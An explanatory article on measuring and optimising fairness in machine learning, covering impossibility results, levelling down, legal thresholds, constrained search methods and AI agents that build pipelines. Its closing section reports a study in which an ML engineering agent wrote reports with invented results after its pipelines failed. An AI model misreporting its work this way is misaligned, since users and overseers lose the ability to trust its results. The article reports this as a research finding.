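A model can show no gap when checked separately by sex and by group, yet do 20 points worse for women in group A and men in group B than for everyone else. Teams can rarely check every combination. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status (yes or no) give 80 combinations, many with too few people to measure reliably, so the team has to choose those where it has reason to expect harm.

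The most harmful error depends on the use. Refusing a reliable borrower harms the applicant, while lending to someone who defaults harms the lender and may leave the borrower in debt. In cancer screening, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) treats a missed cancer as much more harmful than an unnecessary scan. Accuracy is a poor guide here because, if fewer than 1% of people have a particular cancer, a model that predicts "no cancer" for everyone is more than 99% accurate. A health service might prefer the model that finds the largest share of cancers with the scans it can afford.

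People can also change how much harm an error does. Weerts and colleagues give the example of risk scores in criminal courts. If a high score sends a defendant to a community service programme rather than to jail, a false positive does less harm, even though the model is the same. They also point out that a city could use machine learning to look for welfare fraud or to find people who qualify for welfare but have not applied. Measuring the fairness of the fraud model would not reveal that the city had another option.

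### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Developers of risk scores often aim for calibration by group. Among people with a score of 90%, about 90% should repay, whichever group they belong to. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes this match between predicted and actual risk as central to risk modelling. A loan officer who sees only the score needs this match, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for applicants from different groups.

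A model usually cannot achieve both calibration and equal error rates, although both sound like basic conditions of fairness. Suppose a new loan model gives only two scores, 90% and 10%, and the lender approves everyone who scores 90%. As in the earlier example, 75% of group A and 50% of group B repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 600 | 100 |
| Score of 90% (approved) | 650 | 100 |
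| Approved, and repaid | 585 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Score of 10% (refused) | 150 | 100 |
| Refused, but repaid | 15 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| True positive rate | 97.5% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 32.5% | 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and the model is 90% accurate in both groups. Even so, borrowers who would repay are four times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A, and those who would default are much more likely to get a loan in group A. These gaps arise without any fault in training, because more people in group A repay and so more of them get the high score. One in ten people with that score defaults, so 65 of group A's 200 defaulters get loans.

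Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 how these quantities depend on each other. Let $p$ be the group's base rate, here the share of its members who repay, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approved people who repay. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. PPV is 90% in both groups, so the middle term is 1/9 for each. The first term is 3 for group A and 1 for group B. If the true positive rates were equal, group A's false positive rate would therefore have to be three times group B's.

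Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns the scores themselves, so it does not depend on a cut-off. Let $x$ be the average score of a group's defaulters and $y$ the average score of its repayers. If the score is calibrated, a group's scores must add up to the number of its members who repay, which gives

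$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Equal treatment here means that both groups have the same $x$ and the same $y$. If their base rates differ, the same values satisfy the equation for both groups only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, meaning that every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores zero. Calibration and equal average scores are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the example, defaulters' average score is 36% in group A and 18% in group B.

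The conflict helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica alleged that the score was biased against Black defendants. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, showed that the score was calibrated. This could not settle the argument, because a calibrated score can still produce unequal errors.

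Calibration alone gives weak protection. If the lender gave everyone in group B a score of 50%, the score would be calibrated, because half of them repay. A cut-off of 60% would then exclude all 100 reliable borrowers in the group. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* describes a similar way to manipulate a score by ignoring information, and relates it to redlining, the historical practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

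Despite the impossibility results, more accurate predictions can reduce several gaps at once, and a team may accept small departures from both conditions. But when the conditions conflict, someone has to decide which matters more, and that decision depends partly on whether the recorded base rates can be trusted.

### What each measure assumes about the data

A third option besides demographic parity and equalised odds is a minimum standard that every group must reach, including the one that does worst. The three make different assumptions:

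| Measure | Requirement for the loan model | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | Decisions should not carry forward the recorded differences in repayment | Ignores who would repay |
| Equalised odds | Approve the same share of repayers, and of defaulters, in each group | The labels are equally reliable for each group | Preserves any bias in the labels |
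| Minimum standard | Approve at least, say, 80% of repayers in each group | The labels are reliable, and 80% is good enough | Allows large gaps above the minimum |

Equalised odds would not have corrected the health algorithm, because the bias was in the label it used, cost. Weerts and colleagues describe the same problem with arrest records, which cover only some crimes and may reflect biased policing. A minimum standard based on true positive rates has the same weakness, because it uses the same labels.

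Demographic parity needs no labels, so a lender can calculate it for all its applicants, including those it refuses. But equal selection rates may hide poor choices within a group. In an example that Weerts and colleagues take from Dwork and colleagues, an employer raises the share of women it interviews by inviting the least qualified female applicants, who are unlikely to get past the interview.

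The choice between these measures often depends on why the base rates differ, which the lender cannot tell from repayment records alone. If the lender used to charge group B higher interest, the extra cost may have caused some of the group's defaults, which is a reason to narrow the gap in approvals. If group B instead has lower incomes for reasons the lender cannot change, equal approval rates might leave more of its members with debts they cannot repay.

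### Levelling down

Demographic parity and equalised odds require equal rates across groups but set no minimum rate for any group, so a model that refuses everyone satisfies both. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss a less extreme case, levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. To add some invented numbers, suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop the disease:

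| Model | White patients flagged | Black patients flagged | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 40 |
| Flags more Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 30 |
| Also flags fewer White patients | 80 | 80 | 0 points | 40 |

The second model flags Black patients whom the original had narrowly classed as low risk. It finds ten more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. The third model finds no more cancers among Black patients than the original and misses ten more among White patients, but a pipeline that chose the model with the smallest gap between the groups would release it.

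Software that maximises accuracy while closing a gap between groups tends to raise the worse-off group only part of the way and lower the better-off group to meet it. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have them. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level would mean changing more certain predictions too, which would reduce accuracy further.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they applied three equality constraints, one at a time, to census data. With IBM's toolkit, they applied one method to German credit records. Each time, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's got worse. They acknowledge that the tests do not show how much of that loss was avoidable. They also cite a more worrying analysis by Zietlow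 and colleagues, in which most fairness methods for computer vision reduced the average true positive rate of every group. Developers could easily miss such losses, because standard fairness reports give the gap between groups but not each group's rate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards instead, which they call minimum rate constraints. The difference is clear when the two kinds of limit are side by side:

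$$\text{gap limit: } |\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}_b| \leq \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{minimum standard: } \text{TPR}_g \geq m \text{ for every group } g$$

Flagging fewer White patients helps a model meet the gap limit but can never help it meet the minimum standard. With $m$ at 80%, the second model in the table already meets this standard, so the third model's extra harm brings no benefit under it.

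Losses to the better-off group are sometimes unavoidable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down from losses caused by limited resources. If a clinic can scan only a fixed number of people, scanning more Black patients means scanning fewer White patients, but unlike levelling down, this change benefits someone.

A minimum standard can still allow large gaps between groups. At $m = 80\%$, groups with rates of 99% and 80% would both pass, but a gap of that size might be unfair or unlawful. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures as useful warnings and object mainly to using them to choose models. A lender could therefore enforce a minimum for every group and have a person investigate any large gap above it. The minimum also has to be high enough to matter. If no model can reach a level that people consider acceptable, the lender may need better data,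 or should not automate the decision.

### The four-fifths rule

Developers can base a limit on the harm it is supposed to prevent. For example, requiring a true positive rate of at least 85% allows the lender to refuse up to 15 of every 100 reliable borrowers in a group. Customers, managers and regulators can discuss whether that is tolerable. In practice, developers have often taken a number from US employment law instead.

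The 0.8, or four-fifths, threshold for adverse impact that appeared in the pymetrics analysis comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups. The first loan model would fail this test because it approved 75% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.6.

The four-fifths rule was written for employment, not lending, and even in employment it does not decide whether a practice is legal. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that regulators with limited resources use it outside court, while courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The parties can also dispute which population to use for the comparison, and the employer can argue that the practice is necessary for its business. In lending, regulators may also ask whether the lender could have used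 a less discriminatory alternative.

The ratio also changes with the outcome it counts. If a lender approves 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.84, which passes. But the lender refuses 5% of group A and 20% of group B, so members of group B are four times as likely to be refused.

Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven fairness tools they surveyed in February 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. Fairlearn was the exception, and they describe a data scientist who found no threshold there and took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit. Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, including false positive rates, and marked results within it as a "pass". Some of these tools may have changed since the survey. The main objection still applies to any software that turns the 80% rule into a general test, because a developer may take a pass as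 proof that a model is lawful or fair.

The guidelines may not last, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, planned to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten* interprets the plan as an attack on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the underlying statute, but software with a built-in 0.8 threshold would then be based on a rule that its main enforcer had abandoned.

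### The EU's duties on bias

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to look for bias and reduce it, but sets no numerical limit. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 10* (2026), providers must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

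The article gives particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as a loan model that retrains only on the applicants it approved. Data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the groups the system will be used on. The provider still chooses the groups, fairness measure and limit.

These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists 2 August 2026 as the original date for uses such as credit scoring. Days before that deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight as reasons.

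Systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that releases its model before December 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for some time. How long could depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

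A lender must know or estimate its applicants' ethnicity to compare error rates by ethnic group. Leaving ethnicity out of the model does not prevent bias, as the health algorithm showed. Yet EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or sex.

The AI Act contains an exception that permits, but does not require, the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed the exception when it was in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The exception already applies, so a lender can begin checking for bias before the duties on high-risk systems take effect.

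An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, limit who can see it, keep it from other parties and record why it was necessary. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. This deletion rule suits a single audit better than a pipeline that retrains every week and needs to check each new model. According to the National Law Review, a joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities in January 2026 recommended keeping the use of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards.

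Seyfarth, a US law firm, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement for employers to report demographic data about their workforces. The proposal would still need public comment and a final rule.

### Can fairness be automated?

Weerts and colleagues conclude that optimisation alone cannot ensure fairness. An optimiser can reduce a measured gap, but that is enough only if people have identified every relevant group and the measures capture everything that matters ethically. The researchers consider this unlikely. Harm also arises outside the model. When a court decides whether to hold a defendant before trial, a judge makes the final choice, so equal error rates in the risk score do not guarantee equal treatment. Once a model is in service, its decisions can also influence the data used to build the next one, and a single test before release will not detect this.

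Automation may also discourage scrutiny, because people tend to trust automated suggestions too much. A developer may examine a model less carefully if the software has labelled it fair. A team might run another search when it should collect more data about a group for which the model performs poorly.

Weerts and colleagues argue that a limited fairness measure is often better than none, provided that the team consults the people concerned and watches for side effects. Not measuring fairness at all, they say, would simply continue current practice. Choosing a measure is no harder with AutoML than with a hand-built model. Automated search can test options quickly, which leaves more time for decisions that need human judgement.

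Their reply makes a convincing case for measuring fairness, since measuring a gap does not force anyone to close it in a harmful way. The case for optimising a fairness measure is weaker, because levelling down can improve the measure while making people worse off. The experiments are also limited. Weerts and colleagues found that fairness-aware AutoML systems were typically tested on only one to four datasets, and they decline to endorse such benchmarks as evidence of progress in fairness. A team that sets a limit should therefore compare each group's results with and without it, to see whether the people it was meant to protect are better off.

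## Searching for a model under a fairness constraint

Once a lender has chosen the groups, the fairness measure and the limit, it has to express these choices in a form the search software can use. Each model has two results, its accuracy and its gap. Developers usually combine them in one of three ways, which can lead the software to select different models from the same list.

### Weighted sums, constraints and Pareto fronts

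Suppose that a search has produced three models:

| | Accuracy | Gap | Accuracy − 0.5 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Model 2 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Model 3 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

A weighted sum combines the two results into one score, such as accuracy minus 0.5 times the gap. The pipeline can then rank models as before, and Model 2 ranks first. But if the lender had decided that the gap must not exceed 0.05, Model 2 would break that limit, and its score would not show this.

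A constraint is a limit that a solution must meet, whatever its score on the main metric. Here, the software looks for the most accurate model with a gap of at most 0.05, and only Model 3 meets that limit.

A model is on the Pareto front if the search cannot find another model that is better on one objective without being worse on another. All three models are on the front. A model with an accuracy of 0.87 and a gap of 0.08 would not be, because Model 2 is better on both. The software returns the whole front, and a person chooses from it.

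The lender could also get Model 3 from a weighted sum by raising the weight above 0.75, but it could not have known this threshold in advance, because the threshold depends on which models the search finds. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They accept that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment is evidence only that weights are laborious to tune.

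In some cases, no weight selects the most accurate model within the limit. A Model 4 with an accuracy of 0.87 and a gap of 0.045 would be the most accurate model within the limit, but its weighted sum beats Model 3's only if the weight is below 0.4, and Model 2's only if the weight is above 1.33. On a graph of accuracy against gap, Model 4 lies below the straight line between Models 2 and 3, and a weighted sum can never select a model below such a line.

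Constraints have a different drawback. With only the first three models available, a search with a limit of 0.05 would return Model 3, which has an accuracy of 0.86, without showing that a limit of 0.06 would have raised accuracy to 0.89. For this reason, Weerts and colleagues favour showing people the whole Pareto front, especially while those people are still discussing what fairness requires. If the limit changes later, they can choose another model from the front, whereas a constrained search might have to start again. However, finding the front takes more computing, and somebody still has to choose a model.

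A stated limit is also easier to enforce. Ramirez and colleagues point out that reducing a fairness weight can look like routine tuning, while relaxing a limit visibly changes the requirement. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and weighted sums for preferences without a clear threshold.

### The price of a constraint

Software often enforces a constraint by charging for breaking it. A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, is the price, in units of the objective, for each unit by which a model exceeds the limit. With error (one minus accuracy) as the objective, the software compares models by

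$$L = \text{error} + \lambda\,(\text{gap} - 0.05)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals for Models 1, 2 and 3 are 0.135, 0.115 and 0.125. Model 2 has the lowest total and is selected, as it was with the weighted sum. The weighted sum kept its weight fixed, whereas here the software raises $\lambda$ while the selected model breaks the limit and lowers it when the model is within the limit.

At $\lambda = 0.75$, Models 2 and 3 tie at 0.1175. Any lower $\lambda$ selects Model 1 or Model 2, both of which break the limit, and any higher $\lambda$ selects Model 3, which has a smaller gap than necessary. At the tie, $\lambda$ equals the accuracy lost for each point of gap removed to meet the limit. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 reduces the gap by four points and accuracy by three, a ratio of 0.75.

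The lender can land exactly on the limit by using both models. Suppose it assigns each applicant at random, with a 75% chance of Model 2 and a 25% chance of Model 3. If both models favour the same group, the expected gap is

$$0.75 \times 0.06 + 0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.05$$

The expected accuracy is 0.8825, which is better than either Model 3 or Model 4. But two identical applicants could now receive different answers.

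### Constrained Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation, the method that Auto-WEKA uses to choose settings, can include a fairness limit without any change to the learning algorithm. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, built a system called FairBO that works as follows:

1. It trains models with a few random settings and records the validation error and gap of each.
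2. It fits two statistical models to these results. One predicts the error for settings that it has not tried, and the other predicts the gap. Both are Gaussian processes, which also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It uses these predictions to score untried settings, and trains a model with the settings that score highest.
4. It adds the new result to its records, updates both statistical models and repeats the process until it has used up its budget.
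5. It returns the most accurate model that met the limit.

The score in step 3 is

$$\text{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; f_{\text{best}} - f(x))\right] \times P\left(c(x) \leq \varepsilon\right)$$

where $x$ is a combination of settings, $f(x)$ is its error, $c(x)$ is its gap, $\varepsilon$ is the limit, and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error so far among models that met the limit. The first factor is the expected improvement, and the second is the chance of meeting the limit. If one combination promises an improvement of 2 points with a 20% chance of meeting the limit, it scores 0.4. Another that promises 0.8 points with a 90% chance scores 0.72, so FairBO tries that one first. Until it has found a model that meets the limit, it uses only the second factor.

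Perrone and colleagues tested FairBO on three standard datasets: Adult, which contains US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; German credit records; and COMPAS data on reoffending. With the demographic parity gap limited to 0.05, FairBO found accurate models within the limit faster than random search or ordinary Bayesian optimisation, and on Adult it was five times as fast as random search. In an example run on Adult, ordinary Bayesian optimisation concentrated on accurate models with large gaps and never found one within the limit. Random search found one, but it was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

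FairBO can only choose among the models that a learning algorithm produces at different settings. With a limit of 0.1 and linear models, a specialised method that builds the constraint into training had a lower error than FairBO on all three datasets (16.4% against 17.5% on Adult). FairBO beat two other specialised methods, and unlike them it works with any learning algorithm and any fairness measure. A lender could use it to enforce a minimum true positive rate for every group, which avoids the levelling down that a limit on the gap can cause.

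Regularisation settings, which limit how closely a model fits its training data, affected the gap most. Perrone and colleagues suggest that stronger regularisation reduces the weight on the sensitive characteristic and on features related to it. At the extreme, a model gives everyone the same answer and has a gap of zero, so a small gap could mean that the model has learned very little. Weerts and colleagues warn that heavy regularisation can also produce a model that fits the majority but fails for minorities.

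The experiments measured error and gap on the same validation data that guided the search, which can make the results look better than they are. In one of the lender's validation blocks, with 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, the measured gap has a standard error of nearly four percentage points if the model approves about 60% of each group. A model with a true gap of seven points would have about a 30% chance of passing a five-point limit, and a search that tries hundreds of models has many opportunities to find one that passes by luck. Weerts and colleagues note that models chosen on validation data may exceed the limit on test data or after deployment. The lender can reduce this risk by setting a stricter limit during the search and keeping a separate test set for the selected model.

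### The reductions method

FairBO changes only the settings, while the method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) changes how much each mistake counts during training. This method reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary training runs, each with different weights on the examples. It works with any learning algorithm that accepts such weights.

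For demographic parity, the method compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate:

$$\left|P(\text{approve} \mid \text{group } a) - P(\text{approve})\right| \leq c \quad \text{for every group } a$$

This differs slightly from the gap between two groups. If 80% of applicants are in group A and 20% in group B, a limit of 0.05 here allows a gap of up to 0.0625 between them.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the search as a game between two players. One chooses models to minimise the error plus the charges for broken constraints, and the other sets the prices to maximise the same total. Each round has three steps:

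1. The software converts the current prices into costs for approving or refusing each person in the training data.
2. The learning algorithm trains a model that minimises the total cost.
3. The software checks the constraints and raises the prices of those that the new model breaks.

The rounds stop when neither player can gain more than a small, preset amount by changing strategy. The result is a mixture of all the models trained in these rounds. For each new applicant, the software picks one of these models at random, as in the mixture of Models 2 and 3.

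The lender's data can show how prices become costs. Suppose the model approves too few people in group B, and the price for this has reached 0.1. The method's formula then reduces the cost of approving anyone in group B by 0.4 and increases the cost of approving anyone in group A by 0.1. The two changes balance, since $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2 \times 0.4$. In an ordinary training run, every mistake would count as 1, but now they count as follows:

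| | Refusing someone who repays | Approving someone who defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The next model will therefore tend to approve more people in group B, including some near the cut-off who would default. It will also tend to refuse more of the reliable borrowers in group A, because the training penalty for refusing them is now smaller. This is one way levelling down can arise. If the weight on the fairness constraint rose above 0.25, the software would train the model as if it should approve even the defaulters in group B.

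A minimum standard leads to different costs. If the constraint required a true positive rate of at least 80% in each group, and only group B fell short, the method would increase the cost of refusing reliable borrowers in group B and leave every other cost at 1. This change would not directly favour refusing anyone in group A. Calibration does not fit the method because it depends on what happens to the people the model approves, and those people differ from model to model.

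Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture has nearly the lowest error of any mixture that meets the constraints, and that it nearly meets them on new data too. This guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. In most cases, the margin by which the mixture may miss the constraints shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is ten times as wide for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

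The researchers trained on 75% of the records in each of four datasets and tested on the rest. The method generally matched or beat three earlier ones. Nearly every method reduced the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on Dutch census data. The method needs the sensitive characteristic during training but not when it scores an applicant, which helps a lender that may hold such data only for checking and correcting bias.

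Perrone and colleagues object to choosing randomly between models because the same system could approve an applicant on one occasion and refuse the same person on another. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that tries a grid of fixed weights on the fairness constraints and returns a single model. Its test results were very similar to those of the random mixture. The grid is practical for two groups, but with four groups it needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds. According to *FIFA* (2022), developers prefer the grid version for large models because the mixture requires them to store every model trained.

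### Later developments

Several later systems combined these approaches. Weerts and colleagues describe one called Fair AutoML, which divides its time between searching for more accurate pipelines and applying the reductions method to promising ones. Cruz and colleagues included decision trees trained with the reductions method in a wider search, and found that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness varied with the learning algorithm. Dooley and colleagues searched over neural network designs for face recognition and found better combinations of accuracy and fairness than existing bias-reduction methods had achieved.

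Researchers are still extending the reductions method. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) adapts it to predictions with more than two possible answers and to several fairness constraints at once, while keeping the original guarantees. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also uses fairness penalties and repeated training for such predictions.

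### Adding fairness to a full AutoML search

Most of this work tunes or trains the model and leaves the rest of the pipeline alone. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, tested a system that also selects which records and features to use. It searches with a genetic algorithm, similar to TPOT's. The baseline version optimised predictive performance alone, while the fairness-aware version minimised a weighted sum:

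$$0.8 \times \frac{\text{nMCC} + (1 - \text{TPR})}{2} \;+\; 0.2 \times \frac{\text{DP} + \text{EO} + \text{ABROCA}}{3}$$

TPR is the true positive rate, and DP and EO are the demographic parity and equalised odds gaps. nMCC measures prediction error using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives. ABROCA compares groups by measuring the area between their curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Every term runs from 0, the best value, to 1.

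Simões and Correia ran both versions 30 times on each of three datasets: Adult, a set of credit-card records, and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Each run split the data into five parts and used each part once as the test set, which gave 150 pipelines per version for each dataset. They report that the fairness-aware version improved fairness by 14.5% on average and reduced predictive performance by 9.4%, while using 35.7% less data.

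Their detailed results are less favourable. The table shows the change from the baseline to the fairness-aware version. For the first three measures, a decrease is an improvement.

| | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalised odds gap | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| True positive rate | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

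On Adult, the equalised odds gap barely moved, from 0.99 to 0.97, and ABROCA got worse. On the credit-card data, the gaps fell much more, but the true positive rate also fell, from 0.37 to 0.26, so the models missed another 11 of every 100 positive cases. Gaps can shrink because a model finds fewer positive cases in every group. Each group's rates would show whether that happened here.

The summary figures also don't match the printed results. Simões and Correia say they averaged the percentage changes, but the nine changes in fairness measures average a gain of 10.5%, not 14.5%, and the twelve changes in performance measures average a loss of 11.5%, not 9.4%. On these figures, the loss of performance is slightly larger than the gain in fairness.

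The average test results can also be scored with the formula that the fairness-aware search was minimising. The fairness-aware pipelines score 0.35 on Adult, 0.55 on the credit-card data and 0.44 on the bank data. The baseline pipelines score 0.34, 0.52 and 0.41, which is lower, and therefore better, on all three, even though their search ignored fairness. A likely reason is that the gaps on the validation data were too noisy to guide the fairness-aware search. Training on fewer records may also have made the models worse.

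### Gaps between very small groups

The noise comes partly from how Simões and Correia measured the gaps. They divided people by every combination of the sensitive characteristics and took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest values. On Adult, three age bands, five racial categories and two sexes make 30 groups. Checking combinations can reveal harm that checking each characteristic separately misses, but some of these groups are tiny. A group that makes up 0.1% of the Adult data has about ten members in a test set of 9,800 people.

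If two of those ten have a positive label, the group's measured true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose there are six such groups, and the model finds 64% of positive cases in every group on average. By chance, at least one group will score 0% and another 100% in about 53% of tests. The measured gap is then the largest possible, although the model's average true positive rate is the same for every group. An equalised odds gap of 0.99 may therefore reveal little about the model, and no search could reliably reduce it. Perrone and colleagues, who compared only men and women, met a limit of 0.05 on the demographic parity gap with the same dataset.

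Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this problem is general. They simulated 5,000 people in between 5 and 150 equal groups and found that six common ways of summarising differences between groups all exaggerated them, more so as the number of groups grew. They propose using the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

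where $K$ is the number of groups and $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s result. They applied a version of this correction to a model trained on Adult. Before the correction, the true positive rate appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. Afterwards, the data were also compatible with no difference. That does not establish that the model was fair, only that the groups were too small to tell.

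ABROCA has the same weakness. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found that the measure can be fairly high in small test sets even when the groups have identical curves, because random variation can only increase it. On the credit-card data, Simões and Correia's baseline had an ABROCA of 0.85. A real difference of that size would mean the model ranked one group's cases almost perfectly and another's almost exactly backwards, so small groups seem a more likely cause. ABROCA also follows no standard statistical distribution, so *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) recommends a randomisation test, which compares the measured value with the values that chance alone would produce.

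Leaving out small groups would make the numbers steadier, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise the people in them. A lender could instead apply its limit to groups large enough to measure, collect more data on the others, and report their results separately with the uncertainty shown.

### AI agents that build the pipeline

Developers can now hand the whole search to an AI agent. The developer describes the task in ordinary language, and a large language model writes the code for a pipeline, runs it and revises it based on the results. These agents usually evaluate a pipeline by its predictive performance, so a developer who wants a fair model has to ask for one.

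Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested whether asking works. They gave two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, over 17,000 images of skin conditions labelled with the patient's skin tone. The task was to build a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Each agent received one of four instructions, and the researchers ran each combination seven times, for a total of 56 runs. The first instruction only described the task, and each of the others added more detail about fairness:

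| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input in about half of the pipelines, with no fairness measures |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
| Keep the performance gap between light and dark skin small | Measured fairness and tried to improve it in 3 of 7 pipelines | Much as above, but 2 pipelines reported results for each group |
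| As above, with suggested methods such as reweighting | Measured fairness and tried to improve it in all 7 pipelines | Reweighted by skin tone in 2 of 7 pipelines |

Neither agent measured fairness when the instruction asked for it only in general terms. AIDE sometimes measured it when the instruction named a specific gap, but did so every time only when the instruction also suggested methods. These agents are supposed to help users such as doctors without technical training, who would be unlikely to write such an instruction.

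The more detailed instructions did not make the models fairer either. The researchers tested the models on 656 other images and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. For patients with the darkest skin, the AUC was often close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Reweighting makes mistakes in a group count for more, but it adds no information about what melanoma looks like on dark skin. If a model cannot tell malignant from benign images in a group, it may need more or better images of that group.

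Pipelines written by experts did better on both performance and fairness. They saved versions of the model during training and compared them on overall AUC and the gap between skin tones. They then selected a version on the Pareto front that avoided a very poor result on either measure. The fairest of these pipelines also removed duplicate and poor-quality images from the training data. Every agent-built model scored at least ten points lower in AUC than a panel of dermatologists.

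Richter and colleagues also found that some of AIDE's pipelines failed to run, yet the agent still wrote reports with invented results. The researchers had to repair the software before continuing. A company that uses such an agent should therefore calculate accuracy and fairness gaps itself, on data that the agent has not seen.

The study covers one medical task, and its language models are now old. AIDE used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and MLZero used GPT-4.1. OpenAI released all three models in April 2025. Newer models write much better code, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do today. Better code would not solve the problem with reweighting, which comes from the data and the method.

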